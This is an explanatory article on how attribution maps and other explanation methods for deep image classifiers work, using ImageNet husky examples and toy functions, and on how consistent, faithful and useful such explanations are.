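# Explanation methods for deep image classifiers: how they work, how consistent they are and how much they help people

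## What does it mean to explain an image classifier?

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "husky" or "fire engine". Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers that control these steps, called weights, are learned from labelled pictures rather than set by a programmer. A network may have tens of millions of weights, with nothing to indicate what each one does, so it returns a label without a reason. For more than a decade, researchers have been developing methods that explain the label afterwards, most often with a heatmap laid over the picture. The need for explanations has grown as classifiers have moved into areas such as medicine, where a wrong label does more harm than it would in sorting holiday photographs.

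People agree less about what should count as a reason for a classifier's output than one might expect from the number of explanation methods. Two people can ask why a classifier labeled a picture "husky" and want quite different answers.

### From pixels to class scores

For a computer, a picture is an array of numbers. A colour image has three for each pixel, the amounts of red, green and blue, and in the common 8-bit format described by Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, each runs from 0 to 255. Software usually resizes or crops the picture first, often to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The classifier is a function that turns those numbers into one score for each class it knows. Write S(husky) for the husky score. It can be any number, positive or negative, and a last step called softmax converts all the scores into probabilities that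 add up to 1:

p(husky) = exp(S(husky)) / (sum of exp(S(c)) over every class c)

An explanation can target either a class's score or its probability. The choice matters because the probability of "husky" can rise when the husky score goes up or when every other score goes down. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), one of the founding papers on heatmaps for deep classifiers, used the raw scores to generate pictures of a class.

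Many experiments on explanations use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the internet. The standard version comes from a yearly competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives its size as 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images for checking the result. Each image has exactly one label, even if it shows several things. In 2012 the organisers replaced some classes with 90 dog breeds to test fine distinctions, and since then the list has had 120 breeds and no class called "dog". *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) puts six classes into a husky group, with separate entries for the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog.

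A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, the filter computes a weighted sum of the numbers beneath it. The results form a feature map, a new grid with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply their filters to earlier feature maps, so the patterns become more complex with depth. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a way to display which inputs produce high values in a given feature map. Many explanation experiments use ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers.

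The other design is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues adapted from language models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts the image into square patches and handles them like words in a sentence. A 224-by-224-pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. An operation called attention mixes information between all the patches at every layer, whereas a convolutional filter draws only on its own neighbourhood. An extra vector, the classification token, passes through the layers alongside the patches and comes to represent the whole image. Attention complicates heatmaps because, after several layers, a patch's numbers may carry information from anywhere in the image, while a position in a convolutional feature map still corresponds roughly to one place.

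Both designs usually finish the same way. By the last layer the network has reduced the picture to a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, its features h, and each class score is a weighted sum of them plus a constant:

S(c) = w(c) · h + b(c)

*A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) describes a common test of current networks, in which researchers freeze everything below this layer and train only the step from features to 1,000 scores. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) reports that DINOv3, a recent transformer, labels 83.56% of ImageNet images correctly under that test. The 2013 network of Simonyan and colleagues labelled 60.3% correctly. Many of the classic experiments on explanations tested networks with accuracies between these two.

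We also need the gradient of S(husky), which gives, for each of the 150,528 input numbers, the rate at which the husky score would change if that number rose very slightly and the others stayed the same. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all these rates in a single backward pass through the network, so gradients take little compute. Because a gradient describes only tiny changes, it does not directly give how much the score would drop if the dog's ears disappeared.

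### One husky, a class of huskies, a pile of explanations

When a classifier labels a photograph of a dog in snow "husky", someone may want to know why it gave that label to this particular photograph. This calls for a single-image explanation, usually an attribution map (also called a saliency map), which is a heatmap that scores each pixel or region for its part in the output. The bright areas might cover the dog's ears and muzzle, but they might also cover the snow, which a classifier relied on in a well-known experiment on huskies and wolves.

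Someone else may care little about this dog and want to know what the classifier generally relies on when it assigns the label "husky". That requires a class-level explanation, more often called a global explanation, which holds across many images. *Best of both worlds* (2021), a study that showed people both global and local explanations, told participants that global explanations highlight "on average, what features the model relies on to predict a ...", while local ones give the features that were relevant in a specific image. It also cautioned them that a feature that matters for the class need not matter in every image of it. For example, a classifier may rely on snow to identify huskies in general but still have labelled a husky on a sofa by its face.

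In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) give a class-level explanation for the class "Siberian husky". They took up to sixty photographs that a ResNet-50 had given that label and extracted six recurring concepts, which are patterns in the network's internal activations meant to match something a person can recognise. They illustrated each concept with the image crops that fit it best. Five of the concepts were noses, eyes, pointy ears, the top of the head and fur, and the sixth was too unclear to name confidently. They selected photographs by the network's label, whether or not it was correct, which is right if the aim is to explain the network, including its mistakes.

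Explanations of single images can also be combined to show broader patterns in a classifier's behaviour. Suppose an engineer makes attribution maps for 500 pictures labelled "husky" and uses software to group them by similarity. Perhaps 350 highlight the face, 100 the snow and 50 a sledge harness. The engineer doesn't have to specify these groups in advance. The literature has no settled name for such a result, so we will call it an "explanation-level summary". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites a method called SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps in this way to find distinct and possibly spurious patterns of behaviour. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) mentions a similar use of clustering to describe sub-populations. This kind of summary can reveal a pattern that affects only a tenth of the pictures, which an average over the class might hide.

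An explanation of a whole category that is built from single-image heatmaps also inherits their faults. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) recounts how a team at Oregon State University set out to explain whole categories, decided that they couldn't do so credibly without solid single-image explanations, and went back to work on heatmaps. Inference in the other direction is risky too, because a simplified model of the entire network may give an inaccurate reason for a particular prediction, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* warns.

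### "Why husky?" and "why dog?"

The phrase "class-level" has a second meaning. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a map that explains a narrow class ("why husky?") rather than a broad group ("why dog?"). Such a map still explains one image, so in the terms used above it is a single-image explanation.

Elisha and colleagues' Reference-Frame and Granularity taxonomy sorts attribution maps along two axes. Granularity is how specific the explained class is. A map for "husky" should highlight whatever separates huskies from other dogs, such as the fur pattern or blue eyes, while a map for "dog" should highlight features that dogs share. The reference frame is what the class is compared with, if anything. A pointwise explanation answers "why husky?", while a contrastive one answers "why husky and not shih-tzu?". Elisha and colleagues point out that a map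 of fur texture may be a good answer to the shih-tzu question but irrelevant to someone asking why the picture shows a dog and not a cat. A viewer cannot tell which question a map is meant to answer unless the question is given with it.

The axes can sound like a matter of presentation, but they change the quantity that the method explains. To make existing heatmap methods answer the different questions, Elisha and colleagues kept the core computation and replaced the score that goes into it:

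| Question | Reference frame | What the map explains |
|---|---|---|
| Why husky? | pointwise | S(husky) |
| Why husky and not shih-tzu? | contrastive | S(husky) − S(shih-tzu) |
| Why husky and not other dogs? | contrastive | S(husky) − sum of S over the other breeds |
| Why dog? | pointwise | sum of S over all breeds |
| Why dog and not cat? | contrastive | sum over dog classes − sum over cat classes |

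An ImageNet classifier has no single "dog" score, so an answer to "why dog?" has to explain the sum of the scores for all the dog classes. Summing can make comparisons uneven, though. In the paper's example, the group "car" has ten members, so "why a sports car and not other cars?" compares one score with the sum of nine others. With raw scores, the resulting map may reflect limousines, jeeps and ambulances more than the sports car. Averaging the nine scores instead would give the two sides equal weight.

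The contrast between two single classes has a clearer mathematical basis. Under the softmax formula, S(husky) − S(shih-tzu) is exactly the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Each score is a weighted sum of the same features h, so the difference is (w(husky) − w(shih-tzu)) · h plus a constant, and any feature with equal weight in both classes cancels out.

That cancelling helps with look-alike breeds. When Herdt and Otero Baguer extracted six concepts for the Alaskan malamute, they got noses, eyes and ears again, almost identical to the husky set. They then asked what favours malamute over husky across many images, using a separately trained linear classifier on an inner layer rather than the subtraction above. This time the malamute concepts included dog feet on grass, plain grass and what looked like the tops of human heads, none of which has any bearing on a dog's breed.

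To test the suspicion about people, they pasted a person into the corner of sixty pictures that the network had labelled "Siberian husky". The average husky probability fell from 0.377 to 0.265, and the average malamute probability rose from 0.203 to the same value. With a black patch in place of the person, the averages were 0.342 and 0.189, so covering part of the picture does not by itself explain the shift. The pasted person came from a photograph that the network had labelled "malamute", so something particular to that crop may have contributed. Still, the contrastive account pointed to a dependence that was not apparent from the ordinary class-level account.

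Along with the taxonomy, Elisha and colleagues propose four new scores for grading contrastive and group maps. Their experiments cover only methods that produce one map per question and leave out explanations built from concepts, so their granularity axis does not replace the distinction between one image and many. Contrastive questions can be about one image or many, as the malamute example shows.

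### Consistency, faithfulness and usefulness

Once we know what an explanation is meant to explain, we can judge how good it is. Researchers commonly discuss three qualities of explanations, but often don't distinguish between them.

Consistency is how much explanations stay the same across changes that should not matter. These include changes to the image, such as imperceptible edits to a few pixels, and retraining the classifier on the same data from a different random start. They also include switching to another explanation method or changing a setting within the same method, such as the blank or blurred picture that represents "no information".

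Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what drives the classifier's output, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that an explanation of text can be persuasive and still miss the computation that produced the answer. Similarly, a heatmap centred on a husky's face would look right to anyone who knows dogs, even if the classifier's score had come from the snow in the image.

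Nobody can check faithfulness directly, because a network contains no readable list of its reasons. Researchers instead use proxies, such as blanking out the pixels that a heatmap marks as brightest and seeing whether the classifier's score falls. These proxies rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a measure of faithfulness must specify its comparisons, its assessments and how it aggregates them, and that the setting must justify those choices. Its worked example is the US bank Wells Fargo's procedure for telling people why it denied them credit, where disclosure rules bear on those choices. For a heatmap, the equivalent choices would include what to paint over the blanked pixels and whether to average the results over all classes.

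An explanation's usefulness is how much it improves what people can do, compared with people who see the same images and predictions but no explanation (the no-explanation condition). The result depends heavily on the task. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* criticizes the common practice of asking people to label the images themselves when the aim is for them to understand the network. People are good at naming what they see, so if the network is also accurate, their labels will usually match its predictions whether or not the explanation taught them anything. Forward simulation, in which people predict the classifier's output, is closer to the aim.

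Some invented cases show how far apart these qualities can lie.

- A program draws a circle in the middle of every picture and calls it the explanation. It is perfectly consistent, whatever the image or the network. It is also uninformative, though it might pass for a real heatmap, since photographers tend to put the dog in the middle.
- A company prints out all the weights of its classifier. For the base version of the vision transformer that means 86 million numbers, or 86,000 pages at a thousand to the page. Nothing that drives the output is missing, and no reader is any the wiser. Nor is the printout consistent, because retraining would change the numbers on practically every page.
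- A dog breeder writes five notes on how to tell a husky from a malamute, and the software shows one at random beside each picture. Novices get better at naming the breeds. The notes have nothing to do with the network, and the same picture gets a different one each time.

Not everyone separates faithfulness from usefulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models, defines an explanation as faithful if people or programs that see it get better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. This definition is measurable, but it makes faithfulness depend on the observer. A computer could use a printout of the 86 million weights to predict every output exactly, while a person could predict nothing from it. It seems odd to call the same printout faithful for the computer and unfaithful for the person.

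*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help to uncover faithful ones, but grants that the link may depend on how faithfulness is measured. The centred circle shows that a robust explanation is not necessarily faithful. A faithful explanation also sometimes has to change. If an invisible edit to the photograph switches the classifier from relying on ears to relying on snow, a faithful map will change too. And if two networks trained on the same pictures rely on different things, one on ears and the other on snow, a method that returns the same map for both is wrong about at least one of them.

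## How is a single prediction explained?

Most explanations of a single prediction are attribution maps. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for calculating the scores in these maps, and the methods require different kinds of access to the classifier. Some use gradients or internal activations, so the user must have the network itself. Others feed the classifier altered pictures and record its outputs, so they also work when a company offers the classifier only as an online service.

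A toy classifier makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose it recognises huskies by their eyes alone, and one visible eye is enough. If x is the amount of eye on show, from 0 to 2, its husky score is

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The score rises from 0 to 1 as the first eye appears and then stays at 1. Our photograph shows both eyes, so x = 2. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the same function, without the eye example, to show what can go wrong with gradients.

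### Gradients

The plain gradient is the heatmap that Simonyan and colleagues introduced in 2013. To get one value per pixel, software typically drops the signs of the gradient and combines the three colours, for instance by adding them:

map(pixel) = |∂S/∂red| + |∂S/∂green| + |∂S/∂blue|

At x = 2 the toy score is flat, so the gradient is 0 and the heatmap is blank, even though this classifier uses only eyes. A popular variant multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, but 2 × 0 is still 0. Sundararajan and colleagues defined a formal requirement, called sensitivity, that rules out this failure. It compares the photograph with a reference image that represents the absence of information, such as an all-black one. If the two images differ in a single feature and get different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero score.

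Gradient maps of real photographs also tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the gradient maps of many copies of the picture, each with random noise added. *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) used 50 copies. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that the average of the signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a smoothed classifier, whose output is the original classifier's average output over noisy copies. Averaging absolute values instead breaks this equivalence. In the toy case, SmoothGrad changes very little because small amounts of noise around x = 2 never reach the sloping part of the function.

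Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. An ordinary backward pass lets the gradient through only the ReLUs that were active for this picture. Guided Backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU. The maps are crisp and show fine outlines, but *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) found that the maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical in a photograph with both animals, so the method is a poor way to answer "why husky?"

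Integrated Gradients deals with the flat region directly. It starts at the reference input r, moves in a straight line to the photograph x, and averages the gradient along the way:

IG(i) = (x(i) − r(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(r + t(x − r))/∂x(i) dt

In the toy case, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2, and multiplying by 2 − 0 gives 1. That equals f(2) − f(0), the difference in score between the photograph and the reference. This equality, called completeness, holds for any network whose gradient exists almost everywhere along the line. If the toy classifier took the two eyes as separate inputs, each would get an attribution of 0.5.

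Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and they advised users to check that the scores add up to the difference in output. The check is useful even for the toy function, where their summation formula gives 0.9 with 20 steps and 0.98 with 100 if the software takes the slope at the kink (x = 1) to be zero.

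The reference input is harder to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition and want the reference's score to be near zero, but they point out that a low score isn't enough. A photograph of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed change might score zero for "elephant", and a map computed from it would contain traces of the microscope. With a black reference, x(i) − r(i) is zero for every black pixel, so a husky's black nose can get no credit, however the classifier uses it. Other options are a grey or blurred image, or an average over many training pictures.

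Sarpong and Commey give a small example of how much the reference matters. For f = a × b with both inputs equal to 1, Integrated Gradients assigns 1/2 to each input if the reference is a = 0, b = 0, but assigns everything to b if the reference is a = 1, b = 0. Both answers are valid because they explain changes from different starting points.

The path can also be changed. A straight line from black to the photograph passes through dim pictures unlike anything in the classifier's training, and the classifier's behaviour on them counts as much as its behaviour near the photograph. Murphy and Shrestha (2026) demonstrated this problem in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, using a function of two inputs. They moved a bump in the function around a circle, always far from the point they were explaining, and the integrated gradient changed sharply when the bump crossed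 the line from the reference to that point.

Their alternative, Reveal-IG, moves through probability distributions instead of single pictures. At the start, every colour value is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, on a scale that puts typical pixel values in that range. The means then move towards the photograph's actual values while the noise shrinks, to a standard deviation of 0.25 in the main experiments. At each of 50 steps, the method draws 10 noisy pictures and works out how the classifier's average score responds to the changing means and noise levels. A modified form of completeness still holds, in which the scores add up to the change in that average score, which need not match the score of the clean photograph. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, Reveal-IG came first or second on every measure that Murphy and Shrestha reported.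 Its lead was largest on measures that considered whether a pixel counted for or against the class. The distant bump still had a weaker effect.

All these methods need access to the network's gradients. Katakam timed several on a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The plain gradient took 11 milliseconds per picture, SmoothGrad with 50 copies took 104, and Integrated Gradients with 50 steps took 132. Reveal-IG, with 500 gradient evaluations, should take roughly ten times as long as Integrated Gradients. Katakam's own method is close to the fast end of this range. It multiplies the plain gradient by a weight for each pixel position, based on how large the gradients there were across the training set. On tiny test images, it worked well when the evidence was always in the same place. When shapes moved and turned, its overlap with the true shape was only 0.233, compared with 0.540 for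 Integrated Gradients.

The user has to choose the noise level and number of copies for SmoothGrad, and the reference, path and number of steps for Integrated Gradients. The user also has to decide whether to keep the signs of the attribution scores. Without the signs, the map doesn't show whether a region supports "husky" or another breed.

### Activation maps

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, where the patterns are more complex than edges but still have a position in the picture. It first gives each feature map, or channel, a weight for the class. The weight is the gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, averaged over all positions. It then adds up the weighted channels and replaces negative results with zero, a step known as rectification:

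weight(k) = average over positions of ∂S(husky)/∂A(k)

map = max(0, sum over k of weight(k) × A(k))

Suppose there are two channels, each 2 by 2 cells, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2.

| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | After rectification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |

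Only the top-left cell remains, with a value of 2. Selvaraju and colleagues rectify the map to keep only the regions that support the class. They found that without this step the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too. Reversing the sign of the gradients shows which regions count against the class. The weights become −0.5 and 0.2, and only the bottom-right cell remains, with a value of 0.6.

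In a ResNet-50, the features h in the formula for the class score are averages of the last feature maps, so the cells of the map before rectification add up exactly to the class score minus its constant. Rectification changes this total, from 1.4 to 2 in the table, so the finished map does not show how the score is divided among the cells. Networks with more layers after the last convolution lack the exact sum even before rectification, because a channel's gradient can then vary from place to place. If the gradient is positive on the dog's face and negative on the snow, its average may be close to zero, and the channel nearly disappears from the map. A later variant, HiResCAM, avoids this by multiplying each cell by its own gradient.

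Grad-CAM maps are coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer had 14 by 14 cells, so each cell stands for 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel picture. Software enlarges the grid smoothly to fit the photograph, which makes the map look more precise than it is. With small pictures, the grid can be much smaller. Katakam found a map of 2 by 2 cells in one experiment, and its brightest point fell on a relevant object in 0.2% of the pictures, although those objects covered 16% of the area. To recover detail, Selvaraju and colleagues also multiply the Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. The product shows fine outlines within the region that Grad-CAM highlights for the class.

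Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and took 16 milliseconds in Katakam's timings. Score-CAM uses no gradients. It masks the photograph with each channel in turn and uses the resulting class score as that channel's weight. This takes one forward pass per channel, or 2,048 for the last layer of a ResNet-50. The user must choose the layer for any of these methods. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from shallower layers separated the classes less well.

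### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the class score itself. It places the whole husky score at the output and passes it backwards one layer at a time, so that every unit distributes what it has received among the units that fed it. The basic rule makes the shares proportional to the contributions. If unit i sent z(i,j) to unit j, which is its activation times the connecting weight, then

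R(i) = sum over j of R(j) × z(i,j) / (sum of all contributions to j)

A unit with relevance 8 and contributions of 3 and 1 passes back 6 and 2. When contributions nearly cancel, the shares can become very large. Contributions of 3 and −2 total 1, so the same unit passes back 24 and −16. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the total in the denominator. If the constant is 1, to keep the arithmetic easy, the shares are 12 and −8. These add up to 4, so half of the relevance is lost. Another rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. According to Sarpong and Commey, practitioners often use different rules in different layers because the combination works better than any single rule. DeepLIFT, a closely related method, distributes the difference between each unit's activation for the photograph and its activation for a reference input.

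Critics object that the result depends on how a network does its arithmetic, even if the outputs are the same. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks to show this:

f(a, b) = max(0, max(0, a) − 1 − max(0, b))

g(a, b) = max(0, max(0, a − 1) − max(0, b))

The two networks give the same output for every a and b. At a = 3 and b = 1, both return 1. If constants receive no share, the basic rule assigns a and b scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated Gradients from a reference of zero gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Sundararajan and colleagues use the term implementation invariance for this property, that networks with identical outputs get identical scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also lists DeepLIFT and relevance propagation among the methods that lack it, while SmoothGrad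 and Shapley-based scores have it.

This is a clear defect for someone who wants to know how the output depends on the picture, since training could produce either network by accident. But it seems reasonable for an explanation to depend somewhat on the internal steps if the goal is to learn how this particular network arrived at its output.

Transformers need further rules, because attention mixes information between patches. The simplest approach, attention rollout, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers without computing relevance. It first averages each layer's weight matrix with an identity matrix, to account for the part of each patch's numbers that bypasses attention. In the product, the row for the classification token gives a score for each of the 196 patches. The calculation doesn't use a class score, so the map is the same for "husky" as for "shih-tzu". It also leaves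 out the layers between the attention steps. A transformer version of relevance propagation starts from the score of one class and passes it back through both kinds of layer. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, list several more recent methods that combine attention with gradients, and warn that such methods may under-represent whatever doesn't pass through attention.

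Relevance propagation takes little compute, about one forward and one backward pass. Programming it is harder, because the software needs access to every layer and a suitable rule for each type of layer, including any new type that an architecture introduces.

### Hiding parts of the picture

Perturbation methods change the picture and measure what happens to the output, so they need no access to the inside of the classifier. In the simplest of them, occlusion, a grey square slides over the photograph, and each position gets the drop in score that it causes:

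occlusion(patch) = S(photograph) − S(photograph with the patch covered)

Sliding a 32-pixel square across a 224-pixel picture 16 pixels at a time takes 169 forward passes. The result can depend on the size of the square. In the toy case, the score stays at 1 when a small square covers one eye, but drops to 0 when a larger square covers both.

LIME cuts the photograph into patches of similar colour, known as superpixels, and makes many copies with random combinations of superpixels hidden. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels are present. The fit gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and the formula's coefficients become the heatmap.

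The toy case shows how much that weighting can matter. It has four possible copies: both eyes, the left only, the right only, or neither. The first three score 1 and the last scores 0. If all four count equally, the best line gives each eye a score of 0.5. If the copy without eyes counts for almost nothing because it is furthest from the original, each eye's score is close to 0.

Shapley scores, from game theory, settle the weighting with a principle. Imagine the regions appearing on an empty picture one at a time. Each region's score is the change in output at the moment it appears, averaged over every possible order:

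φ(i) = average over orders of [v(earlier regions and i) − v(earlier regions)]

Here v is the classifier's output when only the listed regions are visible. Whichever eye is revealed first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a score of 0.5. This scoring rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions: the scores add up to the total change, interchangeable regions get equal scores, regions that never change the output get zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two classifiers equal the same weighted sum of each classifier's scores.

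Other answers can still be valid despite that uniqueness. Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with Shapley scores on min(a, b), the smaller of two inputs, with a = 1, b = 3 and a reference of zero. Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to a, because a is the smaller value all along the straight line from the reference to the input. Shapley scores split the credit equally, because the output stays at zero until both inputs are present. The researchers concede that preferring one method over the other "seems somewhat subjective".

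Calculating Shapley scores exactly requires the output for every combination of regions, which for 20 regions means 1,048,576 pictures. KernelSHAP reduces the computation by sampling combinations and fitting a linear formula, much as LIME does, but with weights that would reproduce the Shapley scores exactly if it used all combinations. With 10 regions, a copy that shows or hides only one region has 70 times the weight of a copy that shows five.

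RISE covers the photograph with many random masks and averages the masks, each weighted by the output it led to:

RISE(i) = (1/(N × p)) × sum over masks of f(masked picture) × mask(i)

N is the number of masks and p is the chance that a pixel stays visible. Each pixel's score estimates the classifier's average output when that pixel is visible. In the toy case with p = 1/2 and each eye hidden independently, an eye scores 1. A patch of snow that the classifier ignores scores 0.75, because at least one eye is visible in three quarters of the masked pictures. RISE scores are therefore meaningful only relative to each other.

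All of these methods must fill the regions they hide with something. Grey squares create pictures unlike any in the training set, so the output may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the hidden region mattered. The alternatives are blur, pieces of other photographs, or content from an image generator that fits the surroundings. Sarpong and Commey stress that these choices define different quantities. Filling a region independently of its surroundings measures the effect of forcing it to change, while filling it with what usually goes with the rest of the picture measures how much the region adds to what was already predictable. The two match only when regions are independent of each other, which neighbouring parts of a photograph almost never are. Most of the computation goes into forward passes, and the user must also choose the regions, the number of samples and the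 weighting.

### Masks found by optimisation

Instead of trying random masks, a program can search for the one that does the most damage. In Fong and Vedaldi's version, as Sarpong and Commey present it, gradient descent adjusts a mask m to make the following quantity as small as possible:

f(photograph with m removed) + λ × (area of m) + μ × (roughness of m)

The area term keeps the mask small, and the roughness term favours smooth shapes over scattered pixels. The user sets λ, μ and the fill. A later version fixes the area instead of penalising it, so λ no longer needs tuning. One can also reverse the aim and look for the smallest region that is enough on its own to produce the label.

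Unlike a small occlusion square, such a mask can in principle show that both eyes must be covered, but whether the search finds this depends on where it starts. If it starts with an empty mask, the toy score is flat, so the gradient is zero, only the area term has any effect and the mask stays empty. A search that starts with one eye and a little of the other covered would reach the right answer, provided the area penalty is small. The search also takes many passes through the network for every picture.

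In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how to start a different kind of search, one that selects whole regions and needs no gradients. They divide the picture into 64 regions. The standard greedy search first selects the region that raises the output most on an otherwise blank picture, then the best one to add to it, and so on. A complete ranking takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 evaluations. If the output rises only when an ear and a muzzle are both visible, the greedy search has no basis for choosing its first region.

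One of the two remedies, CoPAIR, merges the regions into a few larger groups, tests the groups singly and in pairs, and starts the search from the best candidate. The other, TRACE, searches directly for a good set of a fixed size. There are over four billion ways to choose 8 regions out of 64, so it cannot try them all. Instead, it draws random sets, keeps those that produce the highest output, makes their regions more likely in the next draw, and repeats. The best set it finds, which may not be the best possible, can serve as the explanation or as the start of a full ranking. In an example with a model that answers questions about pictures, starting from such a set raised a standard score for the ranking from 0.772 to 0.889. On ImageNet pictures, searches with these starting points gave the best rankings so far among methods that only run the classifier forwards.

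Schinagl and colleagues first train a second network, the explainer, which then ranks a picture's pixels by importance in a single forward pass. Its training target is based on two common tests of heatmaps. Deletion blanks out pixels from most to least important and averages the class probability along the way. This average should be low. Insertion adds the pixels back to a blank picture in the same order, and the average should be high.

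Both tests depend on sorting, which has no useful gradient because a small change in one score usually leaves the order unchanged, until two pixels abruptly swap places. Schinagl and colleagues therefore replace the strict order with a table of partial memberships. For example, two regions might have scores of 0.9 and 0.2, with target values of 1 for first place and 0.5 for second. The method compares each score with each target by squared distance, converts small distances into large weights, and rescales the table until every row and column adds up to 1. Without the random noise added in training, the first region's membership in first place is about 97% when a setting called temperature is 0.1, and about 59% when it is 1. The method turns these memberships into partly transparent masks, and gradients can flow through the masks and the classifier back to the explainer.

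The finished explainer produces pixel-level maps even for transformers, for which many other methods produce only patch-level maps, and a user can refine a map with a few extra gradient steps. However, each classifier needs its own trained explainer. To discourage the explainer from exploiting individual pixels, Schinagl and colleagues train on regions from grids of varying size. Because the explainer is trained on deletion and insertion, a good result on those two tests is much weaker evidence that the map is right.

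### Contrastive maps

The simplest way to explain "why husky and not shih-tzu?" is to apply any of the gradient methods to S(husky) − S(shih-tzu), as Elisha and colleagues do. Wang and Vasconcelos (2023), in *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions*, combine finished maps instead. They compute one map for class A, one for class B and one for the classifier's confidence, rescale each to run from 0 to 1, and multiply:

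contrast = map(A) × (max of map(B) − map(B)) × map(confidence)

In a photograph of a cardinal, a red bird that resembles the summer tanager, the head might score 1 for "cardinal" and 0.2 for "summer tanager", while the body scores 0.8 and 1. The confidence scores might be 1 for the head and 0.5 for the body. Each part's final score is its cardinal score, times one minus its summer tanager score, times its confidence score. The head gets 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the body gets 0.8 × 0 × 0.5 = 0, so the map highlights only the head, whereas an ordinary map for "cardinal" would highlight most of the bird.

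The method then does the same for a random photograph of a summer tanager, with the classes reversed, and shows the highlighted regions side by side. Wang and Vasconcelos report that this was 50 to 1,000 times faster than an earlier method that searched exhaustively for matching regions. They can also find ambiguous regions by multiplying the maps for both classes by a map of the classifier's uncertainty.

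A product of maps is easy to compute but harder to interpret than a difference between scores. Integrated Gradients applied to S(A) − S(B) gives values that add up to the change in that difference between the reference and the photograph. The values in a product of maps don't add up to any such quantity, and a low value in one map makes the product low in that region, even if the other maps have high values there. The user has to choose the rival class, the underlying heatmap method, a cut-off for the highlighted region and a measure of confidence. That measure can be the highest class probability, the spread of the probabilities, or the output of a separate network that predicts how difficult the picture is.

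### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is an edited version of the photograph that gets another label. In place of a heatmap, the viewer sees what would have to be different. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, describe the standard method, which uses gradient descent to find a new image I′ that minimises

(p(new label) − target)² + λ × (sum of |I − I′| over all pixel values)

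The first term pushes the probability of the new label towards a chosen target, such as 0.9. The second keeps the edit small, and λ sets the balance between them. Deep classifiers can change their label after edits too small for anyone to see, so the smallest edit that changes the label from "husky" to "malamute" may be faint noise, which is a valid solution to the formula but doesn't help the viewer.

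Several methods therefore restrict the search to images that look natural. One adds a penalty based on an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild pictures of the relevant kind. It rebuilds familiar pictures well and strange ones badly, so the penalty grows as the edited image becomes less natural. Another method pulls the edit towards a typical member of the new class. A third searches through the internal codes of an image generator, so the generator produces every candidate image. This search can fail, and Delaney and colleagues cite a failure rate of 22% for one such method on handwritten digits. The generator may also change details that have nothing to do with the label, which makes it hard for the viewer to tell which visible differences mattered to the classifier.

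Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactuals for misclassified digits and doodles. The participants made larger, meaningful changes that brought the drawing closer to a typical example of the other class. This is evidence against assuming that people would regard the smallest edit as an explanation, at least for simple drawings.

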